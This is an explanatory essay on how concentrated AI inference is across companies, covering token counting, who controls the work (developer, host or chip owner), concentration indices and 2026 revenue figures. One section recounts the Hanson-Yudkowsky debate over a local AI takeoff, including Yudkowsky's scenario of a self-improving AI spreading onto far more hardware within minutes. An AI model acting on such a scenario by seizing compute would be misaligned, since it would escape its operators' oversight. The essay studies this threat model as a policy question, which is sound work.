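# How concentrated is AI inference? Measuring each provider's share of running AI work

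## What a share of running AI work measures

An organisation's share of AI inference is the fraction it accounts for of all the AI work running in the world at a given moment. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as a letter, a computer program or a label on an X-ray. If one company's systems produce a quarter of the world's AI output in a given minute, its share for that minute is a quarter. Nobody can measure this share directly, but rough estimates are possible. Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on whether the work is credited to the company that trained the model, the one that operates the servers or the one that owns the chips, since these are often three different companies.

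### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a polite letter to the landlord about a leaking roof. Software first splits the request into tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word ("leaking" might become "leak" and "ing"), and replaces each one with a number. The request, perhaps 80 tokens long, goes to chips in a data centre that hold the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The chips combine the tokens with the parameters, through multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, such as "Dear", adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. A letter of 250 tokens takes about 250 rounds. When the software picks a token that marks the end, it stops and turns the numbers back into words.

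So this request used 80 tokens of input and 250 of output. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens like a commodity, divides every request this way. But companies count tokens differently. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that some definitions cover only output tokens, while others cover everything the model processes. One company could therefore count the same letter as 250 tokens and another as 330. Many current models also generate long intermediate reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning occupies the chips even if the tenant never sees it.

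The model's parameters did not change while it was producing the letter. They were set earlier, during training. In the basic form of training, the developer's chips work through a very large body of text, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the error smaller. This can go on for months. *AI Token Futures Market* describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. That is roughly right as accounting but slightly oversimplified, because developers train new versions all the time and also run existing models to make training material for the next ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls this second activity inference-during-training and distinguishes it from inference-at-deployment, which serves a customer's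 request, such as the tenant's. Both keep chips busy running a model.

### Local and global takeoff

Competition economists already have reasons to care who does most of an industry's work, and in AI there is another, which goes back to a disagreement about how a very rapid advance would unfold. In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in which a single AI system would learn to improve its own design and, within weeks or even hours, leave everything else far behind. (Ten days later he added that his argument would hold just as well if this took two years.) Hanson could picture the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but found it hard to imagine one project getting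 vastly ahead of the others. "The real sticking point seems to be locality," he wrote. The scenario Yudkowsky described is a local takeoff, as opposed to Hanson's global one. *New report*, a post announcing a later paper on the subject, makes the same distinction using the terms "one-project" and "whole economy".

Their reasons matter here because both depend on whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky thought that AIs built on different designs would have great trouble exchanging what they had learned or improvements to their code, so the gains would accumulate in whichever system made them. Hanson imagined developers with real customers who kept to common standards and shared much of their content, meaning the many small, separable things a system knows. If AIs got better mostly by accumulating content, they would all improve more or less together. A lone winner would need a run of powerful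 insights into architecture, the basic design. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough. He saw little sign in AI research of so many powerful insights coming so close together. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, which in turn came mostly from deep insights.

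### Why count running work

Training budgets and test scores are often easier to find than inference volumes. The main reason to use inference instead to judge how localized AI is is that a model does nothing until somebody runs it. Copying a finished model's file costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips, so a company with an excellent model and few chips can run only a small number of copies at once.

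The comparison with workers can be made fairly exact. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many tokens OpenAI's chips could process in a day and divided that by the number a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. They concluded that OpenAI had the capacity for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on the narrow set of tasks its models could then do. Speed matters as well as the number of workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, which equals the output of 50 million copies at human speed. Better models can also reduce the number of copies a developer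 can run. GovAI notes that if a new model performs better because it uses more computation on each request, each copy needs more computing power and the developer can serve fewer of them at once.

This is also why people who worry about power, rather than market competition, look at the size of AI workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that automation could empower small groups that have many AIs working for them, because those groups would depend less on other people's labour.

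The defence assumes that chips are scarce. In 2008 Yudkowsky assumed nearly the opposite. In *Hard takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that plenty of fast computers would already be available to run a correct design, and he asked readers to imagine an AI that spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Hanson's later account of the local scenario, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, likewise begins with a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". If takeoff happened this way, the winning project's share of the world's inference would be close to zero until takeoff began, so tracking shares would give no warning.

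Compute scarcity looks like the better assumption for 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled how many tokens the world's chips could serve and concluded that, on current trends, a shortage is probably near, particularly for the long inputs that AI agents work with. A large enough gain in efficiency could ease the shortage again. Until then, an organisation that wants to run many more AIs has to obtain more chips.

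None of this makes inference a stand-in for model quality or for training. The three can easily come apart, as in this invented market:

| Firm | Score on a common test | Largest training run (units of compute) | Inference (trillion tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 88 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 79 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose Firm A found a better training method and got the best model from a modest training run, Firm B spent the most on training, and Firm C handles most everyday requests because its cheap, adequate model comes with a popular phone. A is ahead on problems that only the best model can solve, and C's volume doesn't help there. But if a problem can be solved by making many competent attempts, C can apply three times as many tokens to it tomorrow as A can. B's training run is evidence of what B could afford and perhaps of what it will build next, but not of how much AI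 work it runs now. A firm can train a large model and then have few users for it, or publish the parameters and leave all the running to others.

Epoch AI warns that token totals, like those in the last column, don't account for model size, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. If each of A's tokens needs five times the chip time of one of C's, then A's 6 trillion tokens take as much chip time as 30 trillion of C's. A would then be running the larger operation, even though C has the higher token total.

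### The largest share and the top-three share

Two numbers describe a market's concentration well enough for most purposes here. The largest single share is the biggest firm's share, and the top-three share is the combined share of the three biggest firms. Suppose the market above has two more firms, D with 9 trillion tokens a day and E with 5 trillion. The total is then 50 trillion, and the shares are 36% for C, 24% for B, 18% for D, 12% for A and 10% for E. The largest single share is 36%, and the top-three share is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78%.

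Both numbers are necessary because either one alone can be misleading. Suppose C lost 4 trillion tokens a day, with 1 trillion going to B and 3 trillion to D. The three leaders would then have 28%, 26% and 24%. The top-three share would still be 78%, but the market would have three near-equals instead of one clear leader. That is a large difference for anyone wondering whether a takeoff would stay inside a single organisation.

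Economists more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It runs from near zero to 10,000, the score of a monopoly. The original five firms score 2,440 and the rearranged five score 2,280. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is 4.1 for the original five and 4.4 for the rearranged five. The change at the top therefore has little effect on the index. Calculating the index also requires the share of every sizeable firm, and those shares are seldom available for inference.

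The HHI is useful for catching careless comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, lists a leading share of 19% for the use of frontier models and 63% for large-scale cloud infrastructure. The first figure is one firm's share and the second is the combined share of three, so comparing them directly makes cloud look three times as concentrated. Their HHIs are much closer, at about 1,150 for frontier models and 1,410 for cloud.

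The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, is less suitable because adding very small actors raises it. It is 0 when all actors are equal and 1 when a single actor has everything. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships among 740 organisations in AI computing and hardware and found a Gini coefficient of 0.881, which could be mistaken for near-monopoly, but the HHI for the same organisations was equivalent to that of about 18 equal-sized actors. Inference also has many small hosts, and their number has little to do with how much of the work the largest firms run.

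Evidence on real shares comes from four sources: AI companies' revenue, traffic on routing platforms (services that pass customers' requests to many developers' models), the token totals that companies choose to publish, and data on the chips that companies own or use. All four are incomplete. Epoch AI acknowledges that its chip data miss some owners, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) predicts that a growing amount of inference will move onto customers' own hardware, where cloud providers cannot see it.

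Gaps like these can bias a share in either direction. Suppose the count of 50 trillion tokens a day for the five firms misses another 10 trillion. If thousands of businesses generate the missing tokens with downloaded models on their own machines, C's true share is 18 out of 60, or 30%, and the market is less concentrated than it looked. If they all come from C's own researchers, C's share is 28 out of 60, or 47%.

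## Deciding whose inference to count and in what unit

Even with a complete record of the world's AI work, an analyst would have to choose which of the companies behind each request to credit and which unit to count in before calculating shares. The company with the largest share can differ depending on whether the unit is tokens, dollars, hours of chip time or finished jobs.

### Two requests and the companies behind them

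Suppose an insurance company uses Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to summarise a claim. It sends the request through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers many developers' models. The insurer is the customer, and Anthropic, which trained the model, is the developer. Amazon is both the host, because AWS runs the servers that produce the answer, and the owner of the chips. The request therefore adds to Anthropic's share in a count by developer and to Amazon's share in a count by host or chip owner.

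A small difference in how the insurer signs up would change this. AWS (2026) announced that its cloud customers can reach Fable 5 through either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. The insurer pays through Amazon either way, so it might hardly notice which one it has. But according to Anthropic's documentation for the second product, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the software, sets the limits on each customer's use and processes the prompts, whereas AWS does all of this on Bedrock. The two products also draw on separate pools of capacity. Amazon's share as a host therefore depends partly on which product its customers sign up for.

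Suppose a software firm in Ohio sends a request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through a small American host. The host has downloaded the model's parameters and rents its chips from CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI hardware. A count by developer would assign the request to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek never receives the prompt and probably earns nothing from it. A count by country would place the request in China if based on the developer, but in the United States if based on the host or chip owner.

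| | Claude through Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | DeepSeek through an American host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Insurer in Munich | Insurer in Munich | Software firm in Ohio |
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
| Host | Amazon | Anthropic | The American host |
| Chip owner | Amazon | Usually Amazon | CoreWeave |

(The "usually" is there because Anthropic may run requests outside Amazon's cloud for customers who set up their workspace before 18 September 2026.)

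Real chains can be longer. The firm in Ohio might sell a coding assistant, making its own users the final customers, and Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and then rents them out again. Ownership can also be split between a technology company and outside investors, so Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. By that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use, so a ranking by chip owner would put two of the leading AI developers close to zero.

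### Who controls the work

Somebody worried about a local takeoff would attribute work to a company to find out what that company could do with it. A reasonable test is to ask which company can stop the work, which can redirect the chips to something else, and which can see the content, though these are often different companies.

On Bedrock, AWS can shut off the service and decides how many of its chips serve Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates the computing power each leading developer uses, notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether they belong in the developer's total. It includes cloud-hosted Claude but leaves out OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, because the two developers book these resales differently. This affects comparisons somewhat, since Epoch AI puts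 Claude on other companies' services at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing power in 2025, and the Microsoft-hosted capacity at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own.

Access to customers' prompts and outputs has changed even while the developer, host and chip owner stayed the same. AWS has long told customers, in pages such as *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that model developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run. But for Fable 5, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Anthropic keep this content for 30 days, with human review, to catch misuse. Amazon has since changed those terms. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps the content for up to 30 days and Anthropic does not receive it. Amazon's own reviewers may read it because Anthropic makes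 human review a condition of access.

The American host can read the request from Ohio, refuse it or load a different model, and CoreWeave can take back its chips when the lease ends. DeepSeek can do none of these things. It has less direct influence, since it decided how the model behaves and could decline to publish the next one. But a count by developer would credit DeepSeek with a large amount of AI work that it cannot direct.

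#### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls to access to a model as well as to the model itself. The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including, as DW reported, Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. It also asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ, while older Claude models on Bedrock kept running. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic’s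 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that day that Fable 5 was again available worldwide.

Amazon owned the chips and operated the Bedrock servers, but the work stopped because of an order to Anthropic. A count by host would have separated the Bedrock traffic from the traffic on Anthropic's own servers, even though both stopped together. For a closed model, the developer's share therefore better indicates how much work a single decision by the company or its government can stop.

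Amazon still had the chips during the withdrawal and could use them for other models. An order to DeepSeek would have worked very differently, because the American host has its own copy of the parameters. The US government could still order American hosts to stop serving the model, but it would have to order each one separately, and hosts in other countries might continue serving it.

#### The Colossus 1 lease

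The power to redirect chips can pass from one company to another without a change in ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by the rival developer xAI, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the combined rated speed of that many Nvidia H100s.

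The lease changes nothing in a count by chip owner, because xAI, now part of SpaceX, still owns the chips. In a count by user, it moves a large amount of computing power from xAI to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI was using 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic at least a million. If we start from 650,000 and 1 million and ignore everything else either company has built or rented since, the lease raises Anthropic's computing power from about 1.5 times xAI's to about 3.7 times.

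While the lease lasts, Anthropic presumably decides whether to use those chips to serve customers or run experiments, and its staff can change the mix from week to week. xAI has less control, but it can decline to renew the lease and may have the right to end it early, which would matter if the two companies' rivalry became more serious.

Of the three powers, redirecting chips seems the most important for a local takeoff. A developer that suddenly wanted far more AIs working on its own research would have to take chips from other uses, and it can only do that with chips whose use it decides. Stopping a customer's work on someone else's servers frees no chips for the developer.

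### Tokens, dollars, chip-hours and finished work

Tokens are the obvious unit because companies sometimes publish token totals, but most of the text in a total may be the same text counted repeatedly.

This happens because AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running tests, normally receive the whole history so far at each step. To avoid repeating calculations, the host stores, or caches, the intermediate results for the part the model has already read. Reading a cached token takes much less computation than reading a new one. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a test from coding-agent work in which the host could reuse stored results for more than 95% of the input, and they report that such long agent tasks now dominate commercial inference.

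An invented coding task shows how much this can do to a total. The agent starts with 100,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens, and the tools it uses send back another 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. Over the whole task:

- the model receives 5.56 million input tokens, of which only 178,000 are new and the other 97% are cached
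- it writes 20,000 output tokens

One company could count this task as 5.58 million tokens, another could leave out the cached tokens and report 198,000, and a third could report only the 20,000 that the model wrote. The largest figure is 279 times the smallest. A company whose customers mostly use agents would have an enormous share if every token counted, but might have an ordinary one if only the tokens written by the model did.

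Tokens also differ in size because each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a page into 1,000 tokens and another turns the same page into 1,300, the second company appears to do 30% more work. Model size matters far more. A common approximation is two calculations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to produce that token. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which comes to 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. A model with 5 billion active parameters would need 10 billion.

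Measuring in dollars corrects for some of this. Customers pay more for a token from a large, capable model, and hosts usually charge less for cached input, so spending is closer than a raw token count to what customers think the work is worth. Accountants also check revenue figures. But revenue includes the seller's margin. If two hosts serve the same model equally efficiently and one charges twice as much, it has twice the revenue for the same work. A company that gives its chatbot away or uses its models internally can do a large amount of work for no direct revenue. Price cuts also distort comparisons over time. If a company halves its prices and sells 50% more tokens, its revenue falls by 25% even though it is processing more tokens.

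Chip-hours measure the scarce input directly. One H100-equivalent in use for an hour counts as one H100-hour, whether it is serving a paying customer, a free user or the developer's own researchers. This makes chip-hours the natural unit for comparing inference with training. But a host that needs twice as many chips as another to give the same answers gets twice the share.

Converting chips into H100-equivalents causes a further problem, because the conversion is based on how many calculations a chip can perform per second. Inference also depends on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that includes both. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold while rated computing power had grown only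 2.6-fold, so a unit of rated power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in how many agents they can run, and the one with newer hardware could probably run more.

Most people want to know how much useful work gets done. Counting finished jobs would measure that without treating retries as extra work. An agent that fails twice before succeeding may use three times the tokens and chip time of one that succeeds at once, but both have finished one job. However, jobs have no common unit, and a corrected spelling mistake and a redesigned database would each count as one.

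The available substitutes mostly measure effort. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users among its own staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of work a day on Codex, its coding agent, by having many agents work in parallel. An agent that spends an hour stuck on a problem adds as much to that total as one that spends the hour solving it. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced another measure, the number of coding agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. This is useful for comparing hardware, but it doesn't measure how good the agents' work is.

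### Turning tokens into digital workers

The most ambitious attempt to convert tokens into an amount of work is the "digital worker" estimate that Epoch AI made for OpenAI in 2025. A headline about millions of AI workers is hard to interpret without the assumptions behind it.

The researchers began by estimating OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. They thought OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or roughly 480,000, for inference. Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, so the researchers assumed these ran at 5% to 30% of it. This gave about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

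The other method started from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, and the researchers assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which makes 16 trillion tokens a day. They added a quarter for API customers, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Next came the exchange rate between tokens and people, and here the choice of method matters enormously:

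| Basis for comparison | Tokens per human working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known human duration | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The software tasks came from METR, a group that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, so "tens of millions" is inside the range but above the median. Epoch AI also tried an older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess at that of a human brain, and got only about 100,000.

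The estimate's upper bound is 750 times its lower bound, so it is not much use for planning. It does show that the answer depends more on deciding how many tokens equal a person's day than on counting OpenAI's tokens. The estimate also still applies only to tasks that the models can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That is only one employer's standard, and a model can be very useful without meeting it.

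If an analyst converts tokens to digital workers by dividing every company's tokens by the same 240,000, each company's share of digital workers equals its share of tokens. The conversion adds information about market shares only if the analyst measures separately how many tokens each company's models need for the same job.

A newer estimate, based on hardware, depends heavily on which model the chips run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits chip production, to project how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Running day and night, agents using today's best models would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could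 run about 1.9 billion agents, supplying the hours of 8 billion employees.

The same hardware therefore produces 11 to 57 times as many working hours with the cheaper model. Li and Bye say that they are counting hours and that quality varies. But by this measure, a company could multiply its apparent workforce by switching its customers to a weaker model, without adding chips and while possibly doing less useful work.

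### One market with four rankings

Consider three invented providers whose agents all do the same job, repairing small faults in software. Alder runs a small, cheap model that rereads a lot of cached text and often fails. Birch sells a large and expensive model that usually succeeds. Cedar also has a large model, but runs it inefficiently and gives most of its service away to attract users. Their figures for one day are:

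| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including cached input | 24 trillion (60%) | 6 trillion (15%) | 10 trillion (25%) |
| Revenue | $6 million (30%) | $12 million (60%) | $2 million (10%) |
| H100-hours | 1 million (10%) | 3 million (30%) | 6 million (60%) |
| Attempted repairs | 8 million | 6 million | 5 million |
| Successful repairs | 2 million (20%) | 5 million (50%) | 3 million (30%) |

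Alder uses 3 million tokens per attempt and succeeds once in every four attempts, so each successful repair takes 12 million tokens, compared with 1.2 million for Birch. Alder's 60% share of tokens thus comes partly from using more tokens per successful repair. Cedar uses the most chip-hours but completes only 0.5 successful repairs per H100-hour, while Alder completes two.

Depending on the unit, the provider with 60% of the market is Alder, Birch or Cedar. A top-three share would not show this difference, since it is 100% in every row. No single row is the correct one. If the concern is that one company could redirect a huge amount of computing power to its own research, Cedar matters most, provided that it controls the chips it uses. But if Cedar then ran its research as inefficiently as it repairs software, its lead in actual work would be much smaller than its lead in chips.

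The choice of actor and unit should therefore depend on the question. Some of the ideal measurements below do not exist for real companies, so an estimate may have to use the closest unit with data.

| Question | Whose share to count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Which company could move the most computing power into its own research? | The company that decides how the chips are used, including one that rents them | Chip-hours |
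| How much work could one decision stop? | Developer for closed models, host for open-weight ones | Finished work, or tokens if that is unavailable |
| Who could read the most prompts and answers? | Host, plus the developer where the terms allow it | Input and output tokens, without cached repeats |
| Who could withhold computing power when leases end? | Chip owner | H100-equivalents |
| Who earns the most from AI use? | Developer or host, with resales counted once | Dollars |
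| How widely is AI work spread across the economy? | Customer | Finished work, or spending if that is unavailable |

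## Estimating shares from revenue

AI companies seldom publish how many tokens they process, but most of them have to tell investors what they earn. Turning those earnings into shares takes five steps:

1. Choose the market. It could be API sales only (an API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, usually at a price per token), API sales plus subscriptions, or all AI products, including assistants built into office software.
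2. Collect each company's revenue for the same period.
3. Put the figures on one accounting basis, which mostly means treating sales through cloud partners the same way.
4. Divide each company's revenue by the total.
5. To get shares of tokens instead of dollars, divide each company's revenue by its average price per token before calculating the shares.

The arithmetic is easy. Most errors come from mixing markets, periods or accounting rules, and any of these can change which company comes first.

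### Revenue in 2026

The best primary source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, because a company offering shares to the public must disclose its accounts and faces penalties if they mislead, while a private company can choose which numbers to announce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026), and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

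OpenAI's revenue figures come from journalists who have spoken to investors or seen company documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter, up 18% from the first, which implies about $5.7 billion for the first quarter and about $12.4 billion for the half-year. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, though *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) treats this figure as a press report because the accounts leaked.

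| Period | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 26% |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 45% |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 63% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 57% |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 63% |

Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from an amended filing, which Rijo (2026) covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

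The two companies swapped ranks in the middle of the half-year, so the 57% describes neither quarter well. Annual figures would have been worse. An analyst using 2025 accounts in the spring of 2026 would have put Anthropic's share at 26% when it was already 45% or more. Shares change so fast in this market that a quarter is about the longest period worth using.

The largest gap is Google, because no figure for revenue from Gemini, its family of models, seems to be public for the first half of 2026. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Google Cloud as a single segment, with third-quarter revenue of $30.71 billion according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That includes storage, databases and other services that long predate Gemini. It also includes what Anthropic pays Google for computing power, so adding the segment to Anthropic's revenue counts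 some of the same money twice. If we count the whole segment as AI revenue, which is obviously too much, Anthropic's third-quarter share falls from 63% of two companies' revenue to 29% of three companies' revenue. The true three-company share is probably between those figures, a wide range that still leaves out Microsoft's own AI products.

#### API customers and subscribers

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who paid according to use. The remaining $3.2 billion or so came mostly or entirely from subscriptions.

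There is no matching split for OpenAI in the same months. The nearest is for the third quarter, when business and consumer sales each brought in about half of its revenue, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time* (2026). If business sales still made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, Anthropic had about 73% of the two companies' combined business revenue, and OpenAI had about 60% of their combined consumer revenue. Which company leads clearly depends on the market, even though the categories don't match exactly, because a company that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff counts as an OpenAI business customer but doesn't pay by the token.

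The other useful split is by sales channel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put sales through cloud providers' marketplaces at 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023. The 48% is about $7.8 billion. If all of it was usage-based, which seems likely, about 60% of Anthropic's usage-based revenue came through cloud companies. Revenue can therefore be a fair guide to Anthropic's size as a developer but a poor one to its size as a host.

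#### Revenue can grow faster than the work

Compute expense is a rough check on whether revenue tracks the amount of AI work. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reported a compute expense of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Between the two quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144%, while its compute expense rose by roughly two-thirds.

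Some of this spending went on research, so it isn't a measure of inference. Even so, Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't mean it was running 2.4 times as much AI as three months earlier. It may have charged more per unit of computing power, used idle chips to serve paying customers or shifted chips from research to customers. By the second quarter it earned $2.08 for every dollar of computing cost, compared with less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. A competitor with a steadier ratio of revenue to computing cost would have lost revenue share over that period even if its share of the work had hardly changed.

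### Run rates and recorded revenue

Many headlines about AI revenue give an annualised run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, instead of money already earned. The run rate is about the same as the year's revenue if sales are flat, but AI sales have been growing quickly.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's run rate as $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in late May, when it announced its next funding round. Anthropic recorded about $19.7 billion in revenue in the twelve months to the end of June (the 2025 total, minus the first half of 2025, plus the first half of 2026). The May run rate was about 2.4 times that. Both figures can be correct because Anthropic earned most of the money in the last few months of that period.

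A run rate is in some ways better than annual revenue, because an inference share describes a moment rather than a year. But every company's figure has to refer to the same month, and companies choose when to announce theirs. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with a run rate of about $50 billion. Anthropic's amended filing left its run rate for 31 October blank. Using recorded revenue for both companies, OpenAI's share of their combined total is 37%. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four, which gives $68 billion, and comparing it with OpenAI's $50 billion run rate raises that share to 42%. The extra five points come entirely from comparing OpenAI's latest month with Anthropic's three-month average.

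A run rate is also less certain when customers pay by use. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so high revenue in one month does not guarantee the same revenue in each of the next eleven.

### A $100 sale through a cloud partner

Suppose a bank spends $100 on a developer's model through its cloud provider. How much of that becomes the developer's revenue depends on the developer and, in OpenAI's case, on the date:

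| | Claude through Amazon or Google | OpenAI model through Microsoft, 2025 | OpenAI model through Microsoft, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Developer records | $100 | About $20 | $0 |
| Developer keeps after the partner's cut | About $84 | About $20 | $0 |

Accountants call the first method gross booking and the second net booking. The choice depends on which company is the principal, the one responsible for providing the service to the customer. A principal records the full price and treats any commission as a cost. An agent, or a company that receives a share of someone else's sale, records only its portion. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Microsoft, by contrast, sold OpenAI's models as its own cloud service and paid OpenAI about a fifth of the proceeds until April 2026, when the payments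 stopped.

The $16 that Anthropic's partners take is an average for 2025. Reuters calculated it from a draft of the filing, and Long Yue reported it in *Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its own weak spot*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. About $2.16 billion of sales went through Amazon and Google that year, and Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees. According to the same article, OpenAI has told its investors and staff that gross booking inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

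Whether OpenAI is right depends on the comparison. If the partners' cut was still 16% in the first half of 2026, subtracting it lowers Anthropic's revenue from $16.3 billion to about $15.0 billion and its share of the two companies' combined revenue from 57% to 55%, so Anthropic still leads. But if Anthropic had recorded only 20% of its cloud sales, as OpenAI did in 2025, its revenue would have been about $10.0 billion and its share 45%, which puts OpenAI first. The second calculation removes billions of dollars, but it leaves Anthropic with much less than it actually keeps.

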